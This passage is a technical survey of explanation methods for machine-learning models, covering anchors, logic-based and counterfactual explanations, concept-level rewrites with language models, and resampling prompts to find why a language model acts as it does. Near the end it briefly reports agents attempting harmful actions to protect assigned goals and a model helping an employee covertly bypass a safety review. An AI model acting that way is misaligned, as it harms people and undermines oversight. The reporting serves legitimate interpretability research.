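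If you know all the entries in one of the last two columns, you can work out the other. A sufficient condition must share at least one feature with every change that leads to refusal. Otherwise one could keep the condition and make the change, and the decision would have to both stay the same and change. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes how researchers use this relation to list all the explanations of a decision.

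Létoffé and colleagues also give an example in which attributions and conditions disagree completely. A model has two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. For an input with both features at 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the output can't change unless that feature does. Yet the first feature has a SHAP value of 0 and the second has 0.25. Fixing the first feature moves the expected output from 0.75 up to 1 if it is fixed first, and from 1.25 down to 1 if it is fixed second, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP. It is at least a good reason not to look for sufficient conditions among the features with the highest attributions.

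### Anchors: rules that almost always hold

Exact sufficient conditions are hard to establish by queries, because "whatever happens to the rest" covers a vast number of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relaxed the requirement. An anchor is a rule that fits the input x and under which the model almost always decides as it did for x. Let D be the distribution from which the explainer draws altered versions z of the input. Then a rule A has

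precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), among versions z that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that a version z satisfies A.

The explainer looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ, which is 0.95 in the paper. Coverage matters because a rule that repeats every detail of x is perfectly precise but applies to almost nothing else. For the review "This movie is not bad.", the anchor is that both "not" and "bad" are present. To test it, the explainer keeps those two words and replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech. Because the rule requires both words, it gives a reader no reason to expect "not" to make other sentences positive, as the separate weights in a linear explanation can.

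Trying every possible rule would take too long, and so would measuring the precision of each one exactly. The search therefore builds rules up gradually:

1. Start with an empty rule, which fits every input.
2. Make new candidates by adding one condition that is true of x, such as "the word 'not' is present".
3. Query the model on altered inputs that satisfy the candidates. Most queries go to the candidates that are hardest to rank, until the best ones stand out.
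4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2. Record any rule whose precision is at least τ with 95% confidence, and drop candidates with less coverage than the best anchor so far.
5. When no candidates remain, return the recorded rule with the largest coverage.

The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature of x is an anchor. The search took between a few seconds and a few minutes on the paper's examples, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing earlier rules.

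Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model by asking 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict outputs on new inputs or answer "I don't know". For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, students got all their predictions right after seeing one anchor, compared with 68% after one LIME explanation. But they made a prediction in only 43% of cases with the anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, about 98% of the predictions in both groups were right, and the LIME group attempted more than twice as many cases. The clearest benefit of anchors was that people knew when the explanation didn't apply.

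Anchors work worst for borderline decisions. In one example, the income model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his data reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his country, race, age and occupation, so it shows little more than that the decision was close.

### Conditions that hold for every input

Logic-based methods require an explanation to hold without exception. An abductive explanation is a set S of features such that f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on S. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would break this guarantee.

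To find what would keep a decision the same, researchers translate the model into logical formulas and have a solver look for exceptions. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) does this for gradient-boosted trees, models that combine many decision trees. The check is intractable in general, as *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) notes, but solvers often finish quickly in practice.

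Someone who can only query the model has no formula to translate. According to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), checking a single set of features S against a black box means testing every combination of values for the remaining features. The paper's alternative is to check S only against a given sample of inputs, which is fast, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

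Anchors fall well short of the stricter standard. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used logic to check anchors on several datasets. More than 99% of the anchors had exceptions on two of the datasets, one about reoffending and one about credit in Germany, and more than 80% did on two others. An anchor failed the check if it had a single exception anywhere, even one involving a combination of features that no real person has. Anchors are only meant to ensure that exceptions are rare among the inputs that the explainer samples. The results don't show that anchors fail to do this, but they do show that nobody should treat an anchor as a guarantee.

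Guarantees also make explanations longer. According to *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), abductive explanations can grow uncontrollably, so researchers who use the model's internals have turned to probabilistic versions. Like anchors, these allow some exceptions to stay short, but they are generally even harder to find than explanations without exceptions.

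### Counterfactuals: the nearest different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a change, the explainer looks for an input x′ that minimises

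λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises straying far from the original input. The explainer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

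Here MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of age on a common scale, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

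The paper's title means that the applicant doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic. The search used ADAM, an optimiser that follows the model's gradients. Query access doesn't provide those gradients, so an outsider needs a search that relies on outputs alone.

### LORE: both forms from one small tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, a method that uses only queries and produces both a rule and counterfactuals.

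1. Generate about 1,000 inputs close to x with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and randomly changes copies of x and keeps the best. Half the search favours inputs with the same decision as x, and half favours inputs with the opposite decision.
2. Train a small decision tree to reproduce the model's decisions on these inputs.
3. Follow x through the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule that explains the decision.
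4. Find the paths that end in the opposite decision, and keep those that x could join by changing the fewest conditions.

In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is denied a loan. His path through the tree gives the rule "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less". Four other paths lead to approval. One requires an income above 900, and another requires a different job. The remaining two each require two changes, so LORE leaves them out.

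The tree is a surrogate, so its suggestions can be wrong. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE with three types of model on three datasets. The trees matched the models' decisions almost perfectly on the generated inputs. But when the researchers built a specific counterfactual input from each explanation, the suggested change altered the model's decision only 59% of the time on average. Testing each suggestion with one extra query to the model would catch these errors.

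Chance also affects the results of LORE and Anchors. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same inputs for one model of German credit data and measured the overlap between the features in the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors.

### What applicants, auditors and developers can learn

A second loan applicant has a typical income and the same good credit history as the first. She scores 0.3, which is below the lender's threshold of 0.6, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 0.2 with a typical credit history, so her income is sufficient for a refusal with either credit history, and she can infer that a good one won't be enough. The counterfactual that she would have scored 0.9 with the first applicant's income is more useful to her. It can also help her contest the decision, because if she already earns that much,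 the lender must have the wrong figure.

Counterfactuals can show an auditor that a decision depended on a trait such as race, but they can't show that it didn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For both black students, the changes included being white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals included a change of race, but race could still have affected their predictions, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias. Popoola and Sheppard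 (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations of this kind can never certify that a decision process is fair.

Auditors can also use anchors to decide what to test. One anchor for a prediction of rearrest included "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. An auditor can then change only the person's race and query the model again.

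Anchors are most useful to developers when they are surprisingly short. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a model that answers questions about pictures a photograph of a dog. The model correctly answered "dog" when asked what animal was in the picture, but the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. A developer who had checked only the original question would have missed the problem.

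### Choosing among the possible changes

Most decisions have many valid counterfactuals, and the closest may not be the most helpful. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different ones, which the explainer can find by starting the search from different random points. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that, in general, no method that gives a single explanation can always both point towards a better outcome and treat nearly identical people alike. Suppose a lender offers loans of up to £5,000 or from £15,000, but nothing in between. The best advice for someone who asks for £9,900 is to ask for less, and for someone who asks for £10,100, to ask for more. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of explanations, which here would contain both options.

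Which alternative input counts as closest depends on how distance is measured. One of the law students had a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, and the network predicted above-average results. With the ordinary squared distance, the search reached an average prediction by lowering the student's grade average to −1.6, which is impossible, and barely changing the LSAT score. Grades have a much smaller numerical range than LSAT scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. With the distance based on median deviations, the search on the same network left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the LSAT score to 32.4.

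Wachter and colleagues present their distance as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task and person. That works if the explainer wants to help, but a lender in a dispute with an applicant could choose the distance that produces the most convenient explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations cannot deliver the transparency that the law aims for. Fixing and publishing the distance before any dispute would remove some of the lender's freedom to choose.

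Some implausible inputs are easy to prevent. The first search also gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data records as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each value and keeping the closer result. They also suggest limiting each feature to the range found in the data. Unrealistic combinations are harder to avoid, because their method changes each feature as if it were independent of the others. They defend this partly by saying that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and that mistakes can reasonably be treated as independent. They add that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. The defence is weaker when the counterfactual is used as advice, because an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs may also shorten her time with her current employer, which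 might count against her. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for images, where changes too small to notice can flip a label.

People also cannot change some features, such as their race, or lower their age. Guidotti and colleagues note that an explainer can use knowledge of the features to exclude such changes. This makes sense for an applicant, but an auditor needs to see whether those changes would alter the decision. The explainer can run the search twice, once with every feature free to change and once with only those the applicant can alter.

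### When an explanation rules anything out

People use explanations to draw conclusions about other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when these conclusions are justified. Let F be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, for instance all decision trees. Once she knows the decision for an input x, only the models in F that give the same output for x remain, and these form the set F_predict. The explanation narrows this set further to F_explain, the models for which that explanation would also be correct.

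An explanation might exclude only models that behave almost identically to those that remain, so it isn't enough for F_explain to be smaller than F_predict. Günther and colleagues therefore consider the models' outputs on n randomly drawn inputs. They call an explanation informative if there is some chance of drawing inputs on which a model in F_predict produces a list of outputs that no model in F_explain could produce. The explanation must then rule out some behaviour on other inputs that the decision alone did not. This condition is easy to meet, because ruling out behaviour in a tiny region around x is enough.

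Many explanations still fail to meet it. These are the results for decision trees on numerical data:

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | Informative | Informative |
| Some input with the opposite decision | Uninformative | Informative |
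| The closest input with the opposite decision | Informative | Informative |

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions for 100 random people who fit its rule. A deep enough tree can put each person in a separate leaf, so small that it hardly affects the average, and give each one any decision. It can then adjust its decisions elsewhere to keep the precision at exactly 0.95. A similar argument applies to SHAP values, which depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can match any outputs on the sample without changing either. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, which limits how many such exceptions it can make.

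A perfect anchor is informative because everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision, and the closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to x must get the same decision as x. But search methods used in practice return a nearby counterfactual without proof that it is the closest, so the weaker result applies. Adding more explanations doesn't help either, since Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of them remains uninformative for trees of any depth. For anchors, this proof requires that the rules don't overlap.

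These results are about what a recipient can exclude with certainty, but people often need less. If an anchor's true precision is 0.95, a new input that fits the rule and comes from the distribution the explainer used has a 95% probability of getting the same decision, however complex the model. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future research. A counterfactual also gives certain knowledge about one input. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that £45,000 would have been enough, she can count on approval at that amount if nothing else changes, including the model, but the theorem means she cannot be sure of approval at £46,000.

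To close that gap, the explainer has to supply information about the model along with the explanation. One option is to disclose a limit on the tree's depth, but this helps most when the tree is very shallow, and people can read such a tree directly. For models whose scores change gradually, Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual becomes informative if the explainer also reports its score and the recipient knows how fast scores can change. Suppose the applicant would score 0.7 at £45,000, the threshold is 0.6, and a £1,000 difference in income never changes a score by more than 0.02. She can then rely on approval at any income from £40,000 to £50,000. An outsider cannot establish such a limit by queries alone, since the score could always jump between two tested incomes. The lender would have to build the limit into the model or prove it from the model's internals.

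## Changing concepts instead of words or pixels

A rejected job applicant may want to know whether a hiring model would have scored her higher if she were a man. Deleting one word at a time from her application can't show this, because other clues to her gender remain. If the explainer deletes every clue, the model scores an applicant of unknown gender rather than a man. Images have the same problem. Testing whether the child in a photograph affected the model's label requires the same scene without the child, but LIME covers parts of the scene with grey patches.

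To test a concept's effect on a decision, the explainer needs a list of concepts that might matter, a way to tell whether each is present, and a way to change one while holding the others fixed. Changing one concept alone is the hardest part, because it can affect the wording throughout a text. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier researchers had to settle for simple local edits or pay people to rewrite each text.

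### The effect of one concept

Let C be a concept, such as the applicant's gender, that has the value c in the input x. The individual causal concept effect of changing it to c′ is

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x).

The term do(C = c′) means setting the concept to c′ and leaving everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. E is the average over the texts X that could result, since there are many ways to write the same application for a man. In practice, the explainer writes a new version x̃ and computes f(x̃) − f(x), or averages this difference over several versions.

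*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defined the effect for a whole population, originally for image classifiers:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

This differs from comparing the average scores of the men and women who actually applied. If the men had more experience, that comparison would count the effect of experience as an effect of gender. Because the CaCE is an average over the population, individual effects can cancel out. If being a man raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, the CaCE is zero, even though gender affects every score.

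It isn't always obvious which other concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues give the example of software that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's description of a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so the loss of taste should stay in the text when the explainer removes the cough. But a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. Keeping the sore throat in the text gives the cough's direct effect on the diagnosis, while letting it disappear with the cough gives the total effect.

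Gender raises the same question, because it may have influenced an applicant's education and work experience. If she wants to know whether the model responds to her gender itself, the explainer should change only her gender and keep her career as it is. To measure the total effect, the explainer would also have to change her career to the one she might have had as a man, which is much harder to write down. Either way, someone has to decide which concepts affect which before editing, usually by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

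### An edit that changes two things

Suppose an application reads "Anna has worked as a nurse for six years. She manages a team of four." The hiring model scores it 0.50. The explainer asks a language model to make the applicant a man, and it returns "Adam has worked as a paramedic for six years. He manages a team of four." This version scores 0.62, so being a man seems to add 0.12. But the language model has also changed the job, perhaps because it associates nursing with women. Here are the scores for all four combinations:

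| | Nurse | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Adam | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Gender adds only 0.02, and the other 0.10 comes from the job. The same error can also hide bias. If the hiring model scored paramedics 0.02 lower than nurses, the two effects would cancel out and the explainer would see no change in the score. Two extra queries are enough to separate the effects here, but only if the explainer notices that the job has changed, which is easy to miss in a long CV.

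Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, the error from leaving out of an analysis something that affects the outcome and varies with the factor under study. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) proposes ways to measure how sensitive an estimate is to this bias when the omitted variable is another part of the text. The example with Anna is made up, but similar things happen in practice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which altering the internal representation of gender in GPT-2-XL, an early language model, as it wrote biographies could also change people's professions. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that image edits requested in words often altered the background or unrelated attributes.

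### Writing a counterfactual or finding one

Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT write the new versions. Their prompt specifies which concept to change and which to hold fixed, and can also list concepts that the change may affect. They tested this on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which human editors had changed a review's description of the food, service, ambiance or noise. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a correct edit to make the service good is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." An incorrect one is "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", which drops the decor and leaves the service as it was.

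For each review, they compared the effect estimated from ChatGPT's version with the one estimated from the human editor's. Their error score is 0 when the two agree perfectly, and they averaged it over 24 kinds of change and five models that predict a review's star rating. ChatGPT had an average error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three worked examples. A much smaller model trained on human edits did best, with 0.28, and averaging over ten rewrites instead of using one reduced its error to 0.24.

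Because rewriting every input is slow and expensive, Gat and colleagues developed an alternative called matching. The explainer searches a collection of real reviews for one, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service," that has the desired service and otherwise resembles the original. They trained a small model to measure resemblance by placing each review close to ChatGPT's correct edits of it and far from edits that changed the wrong concept. Only this training requires ChatGPT, and matching is then up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

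Matching had an error of 0.52, better than the 0.66 from picking a random review with the desired service but much worse than rewriting. When the researchers added the human edits to the collection, the error fell to 0.09. So the search worked well, but the original collection rarely contained a close enough match.

These results may overstate the accuracy of rewriting, because the reference effects came from texts that people edited in much the same way as ChatGPT does. On *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark whose reference texts come from an explicit causal model, matching gave more accurate estimates than rewriting.

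### UnCLE: old methods with new units

The concept effect compares two versions of an input, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE learn from many. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu and colleagues adapt all four to concepts with a framework called UnCLE. It replaces the units and the way of changing them, and leaves the rest of each method alone:

1. List the concepts in the input. For film reviews, a language model proposes properties that a professional reviewer would connect with the verdict, such as realistic characters or a confusing story. For images, a separate model outlines the objects. Each concept becomes a predicate, a test that returns 1 if an input has the concept and 0 if not.
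2. Choose strings b with one digit for each concept. With realistic characters first and a confusing story second, "10" describes a review that finds the characters realistic and doesn't find the story confusing.
3. Ask a large pre-trained model to produce an input z that fits each string. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for text and, for images, a model that paints background over the unwanted objects.
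4. Run the explained model on each z and give the results to the original method, which learns its weights, rule or tree as usual.

The resulting explanation might be that a truck in the picture guarantees the label "pickup", whereas ordinary Anchors would list several irregular patches.

Liu and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of four datasets and checked ten new versions of each sentence. In two datasets, human annotators had marked the concepts, such as names of people and places, and a separately trained classifier checked whether the new versions had the right ones. In the other two, GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and checked the new versions. For photographs, an object detector checked for the objects that should or shouldn't be there. On average, 96.8% of the new versions met the requirements.

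This figure covers only the concepts on the list. A rewrite that turned Anna the nurse into Adam the paramedic would pass if the list contained gender but not occupation. The prompt makes such changes more likely because it requests a similar sentence with the listed concepts but has no instruction to keep everything else the same.

UnCLE improved the fidelity of the four methods by 56.8% on average, across two text classifiers, three image classifiers and a model that answers questions about pictures. The measure of fidelity depends on the method. For Anchors, the precision of the rules rose by an average of 13 percentage points. The rules also covered more inputs, with coverage rising from 3.9% to 24.5% on film reviews classified by BERT, a small language model. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, removing the highest-scoring units lowered the probability of the original answer more when the units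 were concepts. This may be partly because one object or topic often takes up more of the input than one patch or word.

Liu and colleagues also compared UnCLE with four methods designed for concepts: TBM and LACOAT for text, and EAC and ConceptLIME for images. They used each explanation to predict whether the model would keep its answer on a changed input. Predictions from UnCLE's combined explanations, which include attributions, rules and counterfactuals, were right 87% to 93% of the time. The best of the other methods reached 82% on text and 85% on images. They also made the test inputs by changing concepts, so a tendency of the rewriting model could affect both the explanation and the test.

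In a study with 18 graduate students, each student saw a picture, the model's label for it and an explanation, then predicted the model's behaviour on five altered pictures. Predictions that the label would stay the same were right 72.0% of the time with UnCLE's rules and 63.9% with EAC's attributions. Predictions that the label would change were right 97.0% of the time with UnCLE's counterfactuals and 82.8% with EAC's attributions. Because EAC also explains pictures in terms of objects, the study suggests that rules and counterfactuals are more useful than attribution scores for this task, but it doesn't test whether concepts are more useful than patches of pixels.

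UnCLE adds a moderate amount of computing time. On images, LIME took 12.3 seconds per explanation with UnCLE and 2.4 seconds without it, using 1,000 altered images in both cases.

### Separating the concept from the rewrite

One way to deal with unwanted changes is to make them on both sides of the comparison. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, but it nearly always corrected spelling mistakes too. So they had it rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

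In one test, researchers added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6, so the initial vowel seemed to have lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gave an effect of zero.

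Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Correcting spelling satisfies the first assumption, but changing a person's job to fit a gender stereotype doesn't. For example, if the language model turns Adam the paramedic back into Anna the nurse, the two rewrites score 0.62 and 0.50, and the estimated effect of gender is still 0.12.

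Even an edit that changes only the gendered words may have an effect unrelated to gender, because language models can be sensitive to almost any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Because the two rates are so similar, the first is not strong evidence of gender bias.

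They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, since larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one triage question, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. Repeating the unedited prompt to measure random variation isn't enough. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, 14 of 24 effects were larger than random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

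The comparison can still detect real bias. Yang and colleagues asked two models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman made "professor" less likely by about half a unit of log-odds, a standard scale for probabilities. The models were usually so confident that few answers changed, so counting changed answers would have nearly missed the effect. The researchers warn that a result no larger than the paraphrase baseline doesn't prove that gender has no effect, especially since a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning and the medical datasets were small. Their tests also measure averages over many texts. To explain one decision, the explainer could paraphrase the same application several times and check whether the gender edit moves the score further than the paraphrases do.

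Other researchers try to prevent unwanted changes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has the rewriting model edit only the clause that states the concept and add no new facts. This is easier in the paper's data, where most facts about a person have their own clause, than in an ordinary CV. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the rewriting model can mark an edit as infeasible, and a second model judges each rewrite. Automatic checks then cover the gendered words and the length, and reject any rewrite that names a profession. These checks would have caught "paramedic", but perhaps not a change from working on a ward to working in an ambulance.

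### Building a graph from chains of rewrites

Most of these methods depend on someone else's view of the concepts and how they relate. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, instead get the concepts from the model they want to explain. Their method explains how a model handles a whole task and has four phases:

1. The model labels every text, and its own answers replace the correct ones. In a toy example, the text is "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya" and the model predicts that the papaya wasn't tasty.
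2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish texts with different labels, such as softness and colour. It then marks which labels, if any, each concept supports in each text. The researchers drop concepts that are usually absent or that support every label equally.
3. The model rewrites each text again and again, changing how one concept bears on one label at each step. A rewrite joins the data only if the intended change occurred and no more than one or two other concepts on the list changed. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.
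4. An algorithm looks for patterns of dependence in the expanded data and draws a causal graph, with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the final answer.

The rewrites fill gaps in the original data. For example, if every mushy papaya in the data is also orange, no algorithm can determine whether softness or colour matters.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried this with three language models on three tasks: diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from synthetic patient descriptions, judging whether film reviews are positive, and choosing the better of two replies to a question from Reddit. For the Reddit task, they drew a separate graph for each question, because the reasons for preferring a reply about food share little with those for preferring one about programming. They also had to present each pair of replies in both orders, since swapping them changed the choice in more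 than 30% of cases.

Nobody knows the true graphs, so the researchers tested how well the concepts with arrows leading directly to the answer predicted it. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions, with the average for other sets of concepts in brackets. Each of those other sets lacks at least one of the concepts with a direct arrow to the answer.

| Task | Gemini-2-Flash | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-14B | Guessing |
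|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.67 (0.61) | 0.67 (0.59) | 0.63 (0.56) | 0.33 |
| Film reviews | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.84 (0.78) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.50 |
| Choice of reply | 0.79 (0.74) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.64 (0.62) | 0.50 |

The graph's concepts were better in every case, but only by 0.02 to 0.08, and they failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses. The test also measures prediction, which is weaker evidence than changing a concept and observing the answer. It covers only the arrows that lead directly into each concept or answer, so it doesn't check longer chains of causes.

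On the diagnosis task, all three models proposed nearly the same symptoms, including fever, facial pressure and sensitivity to light. On film reviews, their lists differed. Gemini's included sincerity, for example, and Qwen's included audience appeal. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason differently, but the models could be describing similar reasoning in different words. Chance could also have affected the lists, because the researchers extracted the concepts only once and the result may depend on which texts the model received together.

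Using the explained model for every phase avoids importing another model's associations, but its own associations can still distort the rewrites. The model also marks the concepts and judges whether its edits succeeded, so it may miss its own mistakes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". To weaken the evidence for migraine, the model might write "I feel a strong headache since this morning." This edit removes the mention of light but adds when the headache began, which could matter to a diagnosis. The check would accept the edit if the list had no concept for the timing of symptoms. A model may also report light as evidence for migraine when asked, but not use that evidence when it makes a diagnosis.

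### Concepts that nobody listed

UnCLE chooses its concepts before it queries the model being explained. For film reviews, it lists what a professional critic would look for, which may not be what the classifier responds to. LIME's word-level explanations showed that a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism relied on words in the posts' headers. Few people would have listed headers as a relevant concept, so a concept-level explanation could easily have missed this problem.

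Liu and colleagues removed concepts from the list at random to test the effect of an incomplete list, and UnCLE's fidelity fell less than that of other concept-based methods. But random removal is a mild test, because somebody still expected the remaining concepts to matter. When Liu and colleagues added a concept that overlapped with one already on the list, fidelity fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. Because two such concepts usually occur together, an explanation can still predict the model's answers well even if it attributes them to the wrong concept.

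An explainer can get some warning of a missing concept by producing several rewrites for the same string b. If their scores differ by more than the scores of ordinary paraphrases do, the model is probably responding to something that the list leaves out. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites may then suggest what to add.

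## Changing a prompt and resampling to find why a language model acted

A language model's responses to the same prompt vary from run to run, so the explainer has to sample responses before and after an edit to the prompt and compare how often a behaviour appears. One query is enough to show whether an edit to an application matters to a loan model that always gives the same application the same score.

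Let r(x) be the probability that a response to the prompt x shows the behaviour. The effect of changing x to x′ is r(x′) − r(x). To estimate it, the explainer samples many responses to each prompt and counts those that show the behaviour, often using a second language model, called a judge, to do the counting.

With agents, each sample is a whole run, which may contain dozens of commands or emails, so the explainer also needs a rule for classifying runs. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that an agent sometimes attempts a harmful action early in a run, then changes course and refuses. The study counts these runs as refusals because it classifies each run by its last outcome. Counting attempts instead would give a higher rate of harm from the same runs.

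### A wrong range in 26 of 30 responses

In one case, Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two parameters, max and min. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, the rounding gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

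The rates are 86.7% and 3.3%, a difference of about 83 percentage points. With n = 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.867 × 0.133 + 0.033 × 0.967)/30] ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 70 to 97 points. This formula is unreliable for rates close to 0 or 1, and Newcombe's method, which copes better with them, gives 62 to 92 points. The effect is large on either calculation. Thirty responses are much less informative about small effects. When both rates are near 50%, the standard error is 13 points, so chance alone can easily produce a difference of 20.

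The interval doesn't show why the new names helped. It's unlikely that just any change to the script would have prevented the mistake, because Gemma still made it with the names upper and lower, which also suggest a range. The names multiplier and offset mostly prevented it, but on their own they would be a weaker test than a and b because they practically describe the correct arithmetic.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

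Karvonen and colleagues found this case with CHIVE, short for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits", an automated procedure with four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and about 9% come from the records of agents.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
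3. An investigator agent looks for the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much the rate changes.
4. A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs about $1–2 at Opus's prices, and Qwen3.5-397B can do it for less than a tenth of that. The causes can be hard to guess. The model that helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review did so because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

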